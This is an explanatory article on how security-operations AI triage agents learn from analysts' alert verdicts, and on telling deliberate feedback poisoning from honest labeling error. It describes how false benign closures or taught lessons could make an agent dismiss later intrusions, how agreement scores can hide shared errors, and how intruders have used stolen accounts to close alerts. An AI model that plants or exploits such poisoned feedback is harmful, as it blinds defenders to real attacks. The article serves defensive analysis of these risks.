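# Telling poisoned analyst feedback from honest labeling error in security operations

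## How does an analyst's verdict become something a security agent learns from?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems and investigates security alerts. Its analysts decide whether each alert points to an attack and close it with a recorded verdict, called a disposition. Dispositions used to matter mainly for resolving the alert itself and for helping engineers tune the detection rules. Many SOCs now also run AI triage agents, which use large language models to investigate alerts and propose or enter verdicts. These agents increasingly learn from analysts' past dispositions.

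If an analyst closes an alert about real malicious activity as harmless (a wrong benign closure), an agent may treat that closure as a precedent and miss the next similar intrusion. Analysts make such mistakes honestly when they are rushed or misinformed, but an attacker might also cause them through feedback poisoning, which means deliberately getting false feedback into a system so that it later makes errors the attacker wants. Both kinds of mistake can leave the same entry in the case database, with a disposition, a name, a time and a line of explanation. How much harm a false entry can do, and who could plant one, depends on how it gets from the analyst's screen into the agent's later verdicts.

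### From detection to closure

In an invented example, a payroll clerk's laptop starts PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, and the script contacts a web domain registered nine days earlier. Monitoring software on the laptop logs both events. A detection rule, a stored query for a particular pattern in such logs, matches them and raises an alert. The alert includes several indicators, meaning observables tied to it: the domain, the laptop's name, the clerk's account, and the script's file hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents).

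An analyst checks whether anyone has reported the domain as malicious, whether other laptops have contacted it, and whether the clerk normally runs scripts. She finds that the IT department rolled out a new expense tool that morning and concludes that the script is the tool's updater.

Now she has to choose a disposition. Products name the options differently, but "true positive" usually means that the rule caught something malicious and "false positive" that it raised a false alarm. Many systems add "benign" or "benign positive" for activity that the rule detected correctly but somebody had authorized. She picks benign, writes "updater for new expense tool, matches IT rollout", and closes the case.

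Dispositions, corrections and written reasons become analyst feedback once a triage agent uses them as guidance or training data. The agent can look up a closed case when a similar alert arrives or store a general lesson drawn from the case, or its developer can train the underlying model on the case as a labeled example.

### Retrieval of past cases

Elastic, which sells search and security software, has published how the retrieval route works in its own SOC, including the wording of its prompts. When an alert arrives, a workflow fetches the alerts that analysts tied to a case and closed in the previous 30 days, if they came from the same detection rule. It also fetches the closure reasons, the analysts' summaries and comments, and the verdicts the agents gave at the time. The lookup matches only on the rule, so in the payroll example the agent would receive a month of closures for "script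 contacts new domain" from across the company, whichever domains and laptops they involved.

Three agents then run one after another. The Pattern Finder gets the past cases, the current event, personnel details about the user, and the detection engineers' investigation guide for the rule. It returns a structured summary that includes the percentage of recent cases closed as false positive or benign, whether the activity is rare or common, and a recommended severity. The L1 Investigation Agent (L1 is the first line of triage in a SOC) takes this summary, runs its own queries and reaches a verdict. The Summarizer writes up the result for the analyst.

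The Pattern Finder's prompt determines how much weight a past closure carries. In it, Elastic instructs the agent that the analyst's chosen result "should be seen as the truth", and repeats the instruction for the analyst's written summary. For earlier AI verdicts, the agent has to consider whether they are usually correct on this type of case. So if an agent called an alert suspicious and an analyst closed it as a false positive, the Pattern Finder reads the analyst's notes to find out why the earlier verdict was wrong, but has no instruction to check whether it was wrong. In Elastic's example, the Pattern Finder finds that it has been rating a rule's alerts too severely. An honest SOC wants this correction, but an attacker would also push the agent to rate alerts less severely.

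A single false closure affects the agent more when the rule seldom fires. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. Changing one of those 50 closures moves the benign share by two percentage points. On a rule with only four closures in the month, changing one moves the share by 25 points, and that analyst's explanation makes up a quarter of the agent's precedent. Rules that seldom fire are often designed to detect serious threats.

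Some parts of the design help limit the influence of a bad precedent. The investigation agent follows the engineers' guide first, gathers fresh evidence, and must state whether the new alert fits or contradicts the Pattern Finder's analysis. A false closure also drops out of the window after 30 days. But if the agent followed it on a later alert and the analyst agreed, the newer closure is still in the window and supports the same verdict.

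Elastic also gave the Pattern Finder no tools, and argues that injected content (instructions an attacker hides in text the agent will read) therefore cannot override its behavior. Removing tools limits what a hijacked agent can do, but hidden text could still bias the summary it passes on. A false closure can mislead the agent without hidden instructions, because the agent only has to follow its prompt and accept the closure as true.

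### What the 92% measures

Elastic reports that the correctness of its AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% with the added context and the same model. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand. They now use the summaries, which is good evidence that the agents became more helpful. But Elastic computes correctness by comparing the AI verdict with the closure reason the analyst picked, so the figure measures how often the two agree.

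The difference is easy to work out if one reduces the verdicts to two, malicious and harmless. Let *h* be the share of alerts that analysts get wrong, *a* the share that the agent gets wrong, and *s* the share that both get wrong. Analyst and agent agree when both are right, which happens on 1 − *h* − *a* + *s* of the alerts, and also when both are wrong, which adds another *s*. So:

agreement = 1 − *h* − *a* + 2*s*

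and the agent's true accuracy, 1 − *a*, equals agreement + *h* − 2*s*. Suppose agreement is 92% and analysts err on 5% of alerts, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. If the agent never shares an analyst's error, its true accuracy is 97%. If it repeats every one of them, its true accuracy is 87%. The dashboard reads 92% either way. An intrusion that analyst and agent both call harmless counts as a success.

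There is reason to expect the agent and the analysts to share errors in this pipeline. The agent studies the analysts' closures on a rule and is then graded against their next closures on the same rule, so if it copies a mistaken habit, the grading will count that as correct. The agent can also influence the analysts, who see the AI summary before closing a case. After the other changes, Elastic added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button to its Slack channel. One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. If those notes restate the agent's reasoning, as the label suggests, the agent's opinion enters the 30-day history under an analyst's name, and the Pattern Finder will treat it as correct. Elastic does not report what share of the agreement comes from cases closed this way.

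Imbalanced data also inflates the figure. On the rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts, an agent that always answered "false positive" would score 96% and miss both true positives. To find errors that the analyst and agent share, a SOC needs independent verdicts, for instance from a second analyst who sees neither earlier answer, or from staged attacks where the testers know the correct verdict.

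### Lessons saved in agent memory

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which runs inside the Defender security product, uses memory to learn from analysts' feedback. It began as an agent for emails that employees report as phishing. It resolves alerts it judges to be false positives and leaves open only those it judges malicious, for a person to investigate. If it wrongly learns that some kind of email is harmless, it can therefore remove that kind of email from the analysts' queue.

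An analyst who disagrees with the agent changes the classification and writes down why. By default, the comment goes to a feedback page for auditing and has no effect on the agent. To change the agent's behavior, the analyst must select an option to teach it. (Microsoft left out this step when it announced the phishing agent's general release, describing the agent as continuously learning from analyst feedback.) The software then translates the comment into a lesson, shows a preview, and checks that the feedback is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback. If the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence when a matching alert arrives.

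Anyone with at least the agent's permissions can teach it. For email, these permissions cover managing alerts and reading message content, which is roughly what an analyst needs to triage phishing. Microsoft says authorized users review and apply feedback, but in the documented steps the person who writes the comment also evaluates and saves it, with no second person's approval required. But only a Security Administrator, a high-level role in the organization's identity system, can reject a lesson.

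The conflict check compares new feedback with old feedback, so its protection depends on which came first. If honest analysts have already taught the agent that invoices from a domain are phishing, a planted lesson that contradicts them will trigger a conflict, but if the planted lesson came first, the honest correction will trigger the conflict instead. The analyst must then reword the correction until it no longer conflicts, or find an administrator to reject the earlier lesson. The conflict message at least brings the old lesson to somebody's attention, whereas a false lesson on a subject nobody has taught before triggers no message.

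Microsoft also allows only one piece of feedback per alert. This does little to limit how many later cases a comment can affect, because lessons are designed to be general. In one sample comment that Microsoft recommends as well written, the user tells the agent that emails offering shared documents should come only from one named provider. That single comment applies to every later email offering shared documents.

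The audit record is the strongest part of the design. For each piece of feedback, administrators can see the agent's original classification, the user's change, the comment as written, the lesson the software derived from it, its status, the date, the alert and the account that submitted it. Someone who suspects a lesson can trace it to its source and switch it off. However, a thief using an analyst's password would appear in the record as the analyst. Removing the agent also deletes all its feedback, so an administrator who uninstalls it would destroy part of the evidence, but there is a separate option to pause it.

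This section describes the controls documented in May 2026, when teaching worked only for email and collaboration alerts. The product has been changing quickly. At that spring's RSA Conference, a security trade event, Microsoft (2026) extended the phishing agent to identity and cloud alerts. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that a Triage Agent in its new Perception product could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. A team that relies on the limit on teaching should confirm that it still holds.

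An agent can also stop learning from feedback. Microsoft's *Automate the triage of potential data and user risks to prioritize alerts* described how administrators using the triage agents in Purview, its data-protection product, could move an alert to "Less urgent", explain why in ordinary language, and see the agent adapt within hours. Microsoft's later notice for the insider-risk version, *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025), stated that feedback goes to the company and that the agent's memory does not use it. An analyst could easily confuse the two arrangements, but only the first lets a customer's analyst poison the agent directly.

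### Training on labeled cases

In training, a developer runs a model on many past cases and gradually adjusts its internal numerical settings so that its answers come closer to the recorded labels. The trained model can then be used without the cases, because what it learned from them is spread across those settings.

CrowdStrike, a security company, describes such a loop in Falcon Complete, a managed service whose analysts watch customers' systems and respond to attacks on their behalf. Every triage, escalation and remediation action these analysts take helps train the models behind the company's agents, and the analysts annotate which signals mattered and why. They also score the decisions of Charlotte AI, the company's triage agent, and those scores are used to improve it. CrowdStrike reports 98% triage accuracy for Charlotte AI, defined as the share of its decisions that match those of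 the Falcon Complete team. The same team supplies both the training labels and the decisions used to measure accuracy, so the limit on Elastic's 92% applies here as well.

The labels in this loop come from the vendor's own staff, so a stolen analyst account at one customer would not by itself put a false label into the training data. But a false pattern that did get in could affect every customer who uses the model, and it would be harder to remove. A SOC can delete a bad precedent from a case database and an administrator can reject a lesson, but neither step changes a model that has already trained on the label. The developer would have to find the responsible label among a great many, then retrain the model without it or use further training to correct what the model learned.

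### Four origins of a false label

Suppose the script on the payroll laptop belonged to an intruder, so the benign closure was wrong. The analyst may have made an honest mistake. She had 40 alerts waiting, saw the rollout notice, and missed that the domain differed by one letter from the expense tool's.

Or she may have been a deceived analyst, an honest one who gives a false label because an attacker shaped the evidence. In that case, the intruder named the script after the expense tool, ran it on the day of the rollout, and answered her question to IT from a hijacked mailbox. She followed the procedure, and it led her to the wrong answer. CrowdStrike describes intruders using a similar disguise, making their movement between machines look like administrative work. The intruder may have wanted only to escape notice that day, and the agent learned a bad lesson as a side effect. If the intruder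 wanted the agent to learn it, this is feedback poisoning done through an honest person, which is the hardest kind to recognize.

An attacker can enter a false label without deceiving an analyst. An insider can close an alert as benign knowing that it is not, or an outsider can do so through a stolen account. In a pipeline like Elastic's, an ordinary closure with a plausible note is enough, because every closure on the rule goes into the history. In Microsoft's, the attacker must also choose to teach the agent, which leaves a record.

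Analysts can also agree on the facts but disagree about policy. Suppose the clerk had instead installed an unapproved remote-support program to work from home. One analyst records a true positive because company rules forbid the program, while another records benign because there was no attacker. Whether either label is false depends on what the SOC wants its categories to mean, and if nobody has decided, the agent learns both answers. Feedback features exist partly to teach an agent such local rules, so a comment that overrules the agent is not in itself a warning sign.

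Each case needs a different response. An honest mistake calls for training or a lighter workload, and a policy dispute calls for a written rule. If an intruder deceived the analyst, the security team needs to find the intruder. If the label was deliberately false, the team needs to lock the account that submitted it.

### Kinds of label noise

In machine learning, label noise means wrong or inconsistent labels that nobody planted. Researchers classify it by what the probability of an error depends on. Here, *x* is the alert, *j* is the analyst who labels it, and ε is the probability that the label is wrong.

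Uniform noise has the same error rate, ε, for every alert and every analyst. The noise would be close to uniform if the menu for closing an alert put "false positive" right beside "true positive" and analysts picked the wrong one in one closure out of a hundred, whatever the alert was about.

With instance-dependent noise, the error rate ε(*x*) varies with the item *x*. Analysts will be more likely to mislabel an alert for a remote-administration tool that both the IT department and intruders use than an alert for the file hash of well-known ransomware, which leaves little room for error.

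In labeler-dependent noise, written ε(*j*), the rate and pattern of errors depend on the labeler *j*. For example, a night-shift analyst might believe that every sign-in from abroad comes through the company's private network and close all such alerts as benign, while colleagues check each one. The same alert would then be more likely to get a wrong label at night than during the day.

A real SOC will have a mixture, ε(*x*, *j*), in which the error rate depends on both the alert *x* and the analyst *j*. This notation doesn't represent motive. An insider who labels everything correctly except alerts that mention one domain has an error rate near one on those alerts and near zero on all others. A careful colleague who sincerely but wrongly believes that the domain belongs to a supplier has the same error rates.

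## How often are honest analysts wrong, and do their mistakes cluster?

To judge whether a run of alerts wrongly closed as benign is suspicious, a SOC has to know how often its analysts make this mistake honestly and whether honest mistakes tend to fall on the same alerts. Researchers have seldom measured either, because they need working analysts, real alerts and reliable correct answers to compare against, all in the same study.

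### Twelve analysts and six real cases

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts in a European SOC on six cases from its past alerts. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six cases, but could not consult colleagues or use AI. They labeled each case a true or false positive and wrote down why. The researchers had confirmed the correct labels against the SOC's incident records and its database of machines.

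The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%). They left three of the other 12 blank, so nine of the 69 answers they gave were wrong (13%).

| Case | Official verdict | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Correct and properly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2. Permitted developer traffic | False positive | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | True positive | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
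| 4. Windows connectivity checks | False positive | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Wi-Fi retransmissions | False positive | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Malicious PowerShell script | True positive | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In four of the nine errors, analysts closed a real threat as benign, three times on Case 3 and once on Case 6. Those four make up 17% of the 23 answers given on real threats. In the other five, analysts raised an alarm over something harmless.

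The errors clustered on particular alerts and among particular analysts. Eight of the nine errors were on Cases 3, 4 and 5, and none were on the first two cases. One analyst made three errors, another made two, and six made none.

Nine errors are too few to prove much. Moosmann and colleagues calculate that if Cases 1 and 3 were equally hard, a gap as large as the one they saw would still turn up about 8% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for a difference, because it matches the result of a formula meant for larger samples. Only three analysts did better on one of these cases than on the other, and all three did better on Case 1. If the cases were equally hard, all three would do better on the same case a quarter of the time.

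The content of the cases is better evidence that some are harder. In Case 1, analysts could look up the scanning machine and see that scanning was its job. Case 4 contained more than 31,000 logged events, and Case 5 required analysts to combine clues from several fields. Many analysts complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the machine database.

The right answer to Case 4 is uncertain. The official verdict is a trivial false positive, but the researchers write in a footnote that the machine should never have produced this traffic and call the case "a true alarm". They may only mean that the rule correctly caught a misconfigured machine. But if Case 4 was a real threat, the nine analysts who dismissed it were wrong and the three who flagged it were right. The overall score would drop from 60 correct answers to 54, and wrong benign closures would rise from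 4 of 23 answers on real threats to 13 of 35, or 37%. A SOC that checks old closures against a senior analyst's opinion could likewise mark correct analysts as wrong.

Other estimates are close to the official figures. In an earlier exercise that Moosmann and colleagues cite, four analysts got 36 of 40 verdicts right, and three of the four errors fell on the more complex alerts. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) presents an Amazon Web Services test set for AI investigation agents. It gives a human baseline from SOC operational data, in which experienced analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks and miss 10–15%.

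None of these figures measures the error rate on an ordinary shift. Nearly all the analysts in the field study said they normally ask colleagues when unsure, which the exercise prevented. On the other hand, they knew they were being tested, and they had six cases instead of a long queue.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Of the 60 correct decisions, only 22 came with a proper explanation, while 35 came with a wrong or vague one and three with none. The study's analyst-by-analyst results, used in the table above, add up to 23 proper explanations instead of 22.

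An honest analyst can reach the right disposition and still write a reason that misleads an agent that learns from it. In Case 2, a firewall rule explicitly allowed the developers' test traffic, but only one analyst mentioned the tests. Another correctly closed the case with the note "download Ubuntu" (Ubuntu is a widely used operating system). This SOC wants its analysts to treat such downloads as true positives because they can hide malicious activity, so an agent that learned from the note would start dismissing alerts that the SOC wants escalated.

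Judging an explanation is also partly subjective. One of the three researchers who graded the notes found the only accepted explanation for Case 2, "developer test", too vague. Moosmann and colleagues note that some analysts may have understood a case but described it badly. Experience and confidence did not reliably predict the quality of an analyst's explanations. An analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, and one who rated their own SOC skills low gave several usable explanations.

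### The effect of more false alarms

Two of the six cases were real threats, a far higher share than analysts see at work. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested what happens when false alarms become more common. The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through mailing lists for computing students, two security courses and the IT security office, so most were probably not working analysts. The volunteers judged simulated "impossible travel" alarms, in which one account signs in from two cities faster than anyone could travel between them. They could escalate or dismiss each alarm.

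One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms (a 50% false alarm rate), and the other saw 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms (86%). The researchers dropped one participant who failed an attention check, leaving 51 for the comparison.

Sensitivity, the share of real attacks that a participant escalated, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The median was 0.83 in the 50% group and 0.86 in the 86% group, but the average was higher in the 50% group, at 0.78 versus 0.69. Precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real attacks, fell from a median of 0.80 in the 50% group to 0.33 in the 86% group.

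Most of the drop in precision comes from the mix of alarms rather than worse judgment. A typical participant in the 50% group escalated about 21 of the 25 real attacks and 5 of the 25 false alarms. With the same error rates, someone given the 86% group's mix of 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about 6 real attacks and 9 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.4. The 86% group's median precision was somewhat below that, and its average was slightly above, at 0.42. The average share of correct decisions was also nearly the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%.

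For feedback poisoning, sensitivity is the more important number because each missed attack becomes a wrong benign closure. The median participant missed about one real attack in six or seven. In each group, individuals ranged from catching about 30% of the attacks to catching all of them. An honest person can therefore dismiss most of the attacks they see, at least if they have little training.

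Sensitivity may drop further when attacks are even rarer. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people missed more of the malicious emails when 99% of all emails were harmless. Incentives could matter too. One volunteer in the 86% group admitted escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat, which carried no penalty in the experiment. An analyst whose manager counts closed tickets has a reason to close doubtful alarms instead.

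### How rare real attacks are

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing center in Illinois, recorded between 2018 and 2022. The daily average was about 134,000 in the first part of that period and 25,000 in the second. An automatic system handled 45% of the later alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

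The researchers investigated what had triggered the 14.4 million alerts in the second part. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% and failed attempts for 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%.

The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts, or one in 13,000, and they came from three incidents in about 19 months. One incident produced 1,101 of them. An intruder had broken into a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan and attack other machines, which set off alerts for more than three hours.

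A SOC with so few incidents can hardly learn its miss rate from its history. If the Illinois team misjudged 15% of its incidents, it would miss about one every three and a half years, and that one miss might produce anywhere from one false closure to a thousand. The count of real attacks could also be too low, because some of the undetermined alerts may be attacks that nobody recognized.

### Disagreement without error

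Analysts often disagree about labels even when they agree about what happened. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, but the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers, where a rule correctly detects something that isn't an attack. A typical example is a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java and fires at a company that knowingly still uses one. One analyst might record this as a false positive and another as a true positive that the company has accepted.

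Some alerts fit neither description well. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off a rule for detecting database attacks. The rule matched the words correctly, but they had nothing to do with security.

Failed attacks cause disagreement over more alerts. Yang and colleagues put them in a separate category. In the European SOC described in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), junior analysts dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines along with false positives. A third SOC might call them true positives because somebody did attack. Careful analysts following different conventions could give opposite labels to more than a quarter of the alerts in the Illinois data.

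*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage agent that reads analysts' past decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts, then writes itself instructions that it keeps revising to match them. When analysts label the same alert differently, Chen and colleagues treat this as a difference in operational standards instead of label noise. The right label can also change over time. An alert about a malicious domain may need escalation one week and be safe to dismiss the next, once the company has blocked the domain. The system therefore learns from a recent window of decisions instead of keeping old ones as permanent examples.

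This is a sensible way to learn a company's preferences, but the agent cannot tell a preference from a mistake. REFINE's main safety rule is that an agent following the finished instructions must escalate every alert in the learning set that analysts escalated. The rule does not cover attacks that analysts wrongly dismissed. If the agent flags such an attack, the system counts a false alarm and tries to rewrite the instructions so that the agent will dismiss it next time. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has manipulated the labels, so they do not claim to handle poisoning.

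### Causes that produce many errors at once

Honest mistakes that share a cause cluster on the same alerts, people or days, so a group of similar false closures can look coordinated. Researchers have documented several likely causes but have published little on how many wrong labels each one produces.

A faulty runbook is the simplest cause of clustered mistakes. Runbooks, also called playbooks, are a SOC's written instructions for handling a type of alert, and firms that monitor many customers depend on them heavily. Suppose a runbook tells analysts to close an alert if the firewall blocked the connection. In Case 3 of the field study, the network blocked the connection, but the machine that attempted it was still infected. Every analyst who followed the instruction would make the same mistake, and those who followed it most consistently would make it most often. One of the weakest performers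 in the study reasoned this way without any runbook, writing that the action was prevented and therefore OK.

Missing information about the network has a similar effect. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the network team at the next desk could not explain the traffic either. At the Illinois center, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. If such surprises lead analysts to assume that strange scans usually come from colleagues, they will all make the same mistake when a scan comes from someone else.

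Analysts also develop shortcuts. Kersten and colleagues recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations. In 24 of them, the analyst gave a "404", a web server's reply that a page does not exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. A 404 often does mean that nothing happened, but when a shortcut like this fails, it will probably fail on every alert of the same kind.

Copying earlier verdicts can repeat a single mistake for months. The junior analysts often recalled that an alert was common and usually harmless, but only one searched the records to see how often it had fired. If the first person to handle an alert misjudged it, later analysts may repeat the verdict without seeing the evidence, much as an AI agent does when it retrieves past cases.

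Bulk closure turns one mistake into many records. If an analyst in Illinois had mistaken the compromised database server for an authorized scanner, she could have selected its 1,100 alerts and closed them together. This would have created 1,100 wrong benign closures with the same name, time and note. They would all come from one error of judgment, so they should not count as 1,100 separate pieces of evidence.

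Pressure varies by shift and by customer. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. In the field study, time pressure led analysts to fixate on the first clue they found. The Illinois SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., and the fewest on Sundays, although attacks began fairly evenly through the week. This shows delay rather than mislabeling, but both could plausibly occur on a thinly staffed night or weekend. Pressure can also lead teams to raise too many alarms. Some analysts at outside monitoring firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that they escalate almost anything suspicious for fear of blame or fines.

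AI tools are a newer source of mistakes that analysts can share. If an AI agent misjudges a type of alert and analysts accept its suggestion, the same error is recorded under many analysts' names, and one-click closure like Elastic's makes accepting easy. According to Elastic's summary of a survey by SANS (2026), a security training organization, 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Without such a workflow, Elastic warns, analysts let confident, well-formatted answers go unchallenged. The survey figures measure adoption rather than errors, and the analysts in the field study worked without AI, so neither source shows how often AI leads analysts to make the same mistake.

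### Why agreement scores can mislead

A SOC could measure honest disagreement by giving the same alerts to two analysts who cannot see each other's answers. There is little recent data of this kind. Kersten and colleagues had two analysts separately investigate 200 alerts, including 22 from attacks the researchers had staged, but their main results concern how the analysts investigated, not how often their verdicts matched.

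Begimher and colleagues report that five security engineers agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Some of this agreement may come from the procedure, in which one engineer labeled each case and a second reviewed the label. The cases were also staged, and only 40% were harmless.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If *A* is the share of alerts on which two analysts agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label, then:

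κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When almost every alert is benign, two analysts who label at random in that proportion will nearly always agree, so *C* is close to 1 and leaves little room to do better than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 alerts with the same raw agreement as in SIR-Bench.

| | Many attacks | Few attacks |
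|---|---|---|
| Both analysts say malicious | 571 | 1 |
| Only the first says malicious | 29 | 29 |
| Only the second says malicious | 29 | 29 |
| Both say benign | 371 | 941 |
| Raw agreement | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52.0% | 94.18% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.003 |

In the second set, kappa reveals a problem that raw agreement hides. Each analyst flagged 30 alerts, but they had only one in common.

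But kappa can also fall sharply when the analysts are as accurate as before. Suppose two analysts each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of harmless alerts, and their errors are independent. If 60% of the alerts are attacks, their kappa is about 0.75. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, their kappa is about 0.04, because most of the alerts they flag are false alarms and they seldom flag the same ones. A low kappa from a real alert queue is therefore weak evidence of careless or dishonest labeling. *CTI2TTP* (2026), a study of labeling in threat reports, uses a second measure alongside kappa for this reason. A SOC can also count how many of the alerts flagged by either analyst were flagged by both. In the table, that is 571 of 629 in the first set and 1 of 59 in the second.

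Studies of related tasks suggest that much disagreement arises because experts haven't agreed on standards. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of web attacks, pairs of security experts scored the same material with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.41. After the experts calibrated their standards, kappa rose to between 0.93 and 0.97. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), two experts from a SOC independently marked which events mattered for an alert. Their answers were identical for about 40% of the items and had little in common for about 20%.

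As with Elastic's 92%, high agreement does not show that the labels are right. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes this problem as "correlated agreement blindness" in triage systems that call in a person when two classifiers disagree. Two analysts who follow the same faulty runbook can also reach a kappa of 1 while both closing a real intrusion as benign.

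## Which patterns suggest manipulation, and what honest behavior looks the same?

No attacker is publicly known to have poisoned the feedback that a SOC's triage agent learns from. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because few SOCs would notice and fewer would publish, but it means that nobody has tested the warning signs on a real example. The best evidence comes from related cases, in which intruders used security staff's accounts to close alerts, or spammers and fraudsters sent false votes to systems that rely on users' judgment.

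### Intruders who closed alerts

Huntress' *Plain Text Passwords* describes the closest case. Huntress is a security company whose SOC monitors its customers' computers. Intruders using Akira ransomware entered one customer's network through its remote-access device. Huntress's analysts saw administrator accounts deleting backup copies on several machines, so they isolated machines from the network and sent the customer an incident report. But the intruders had found a text file on a security engineer's desktop containing recovery codes for the Huntress portal, which let them sign in without the usual second authentication step. The engineer's account then began resolving the open incident reports, ordering isolated machines back onto the network, and uninstalling Huntress's monitoring software.

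The analysts found it odd that anyone would resolve reports during an attack, so they asked the customer, who confirmed that its staff had not done it. Huntress then checked the portal's sign-in records and found an IP address it knew from similar intrusions. On a quiet day, resolving reports would have looked like an engineer's routine work.

Huntress does not mention an AI agent learning from these closures, and the intruder apparently wanted only to slow the response. But in a pipeline like Elastic's, such closures could serve as precedents for the next 30 days, even if the intruder didn't know the agent existed.

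Other attackers have gained similar access. In 2023, Microsoft reported that Octo Tempest, a criminal group, takes over security staff's accounts to turn off security products. It also sets up rules in their mailboxes that delete emails from security vendors, so that nobody sees a warning about the changes. WaterISAC's *BlackCat Ransomware Gang Using Sphynx Encryptor to Target Azure Instances* (2023) reports that attackers using BlackCat ransomware took a one-time password from a victim's password vault the same year. They used the password to get into Sophos Central, a console for managing security software. According to TechRadar's *Azure cloud storage hacked with stolen Microsoft accounts*, they switched off its tamper protection and changed security policies.

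These cases show that attackers can reach the tools analysts work in, but not that they would bother to plant false feedback for an agent to learn from. An intruder who can switch off the monitoring has less need to mislead an agent, though a security team is more likely to notice missing monitoring than one more alert closed as benign.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". They wanted to shift the boundary the filter had learned between spam and legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

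Google published a chart of the attempts, but Bursztein does not say how many accounts or reports were involved, whether the spammers had created or hijacked the accounts, how Google recognized the false reports, or whether the filter let more spam through. The case is good evidence that attackers try feedback poisoning when the reward is large enough, but not that it works. It covers only attempts large enough for Google to notice.

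He recommends three countermeasures:

- Developers should prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. They can cap the number of reports that count from each user, or give each additional report less weight.
- They should compare a newly trained filter with the old one, for example by running both on the same mail, to see how much the verdicts change.
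- They should build a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages, which a new filter must classify correctly before launch.

Bursztein does not say which of these defenses, if any, stopped the four attempts. A SOC could use the comparison and the golden dataset by replaying old alerts before and after its agent learns a new lesson. But a lesson about a single domain would not change the replay's results if no old alert involved that domain. The cap on each user's share works less well in a small team.

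### Accounts that act in step

Facebook has tried to detect fake Likes by looking for groups of accounts that behave too similarly. Sellers use fake Likes to make a Page look popular, and because they control a limited number of accounts, they use the same ones to Like many Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) calls this lockstep behavior. A group is suspicious if it has at least *n* accounts and *m* Pages, every account Liked every Page, and the Likes for each Page fall within a set period, such as a week. Each Page has its own period, so a seller cannot escape detection by waiting months between customers. In a looser version, each account has to match only a certain fraction of the Pages.

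Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the paper gives 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week as an example. Investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that the system had caught, and all of them involved deceit. Five came from fake accounts. The other 17 came from malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen credentials or social engineering, so the account owners were probably victims.

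Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to logins, photo uploads and other actions. In their system, SynchroTrap, two accounts' actions match if they happen at about the same time (within an hour, for example) and share a target or an internet address. If *A* and *B* are the two accounts' sets of actions, then:

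similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

SynchroTrap measures how similar accounts are by dividing the number of matched actions by the total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. It then joins similar accounts into groups. Facebook's security team set a threshold of 200 accounts, above which almost all accounts in a group turned out to be malicious. In one month, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Specialists checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious.

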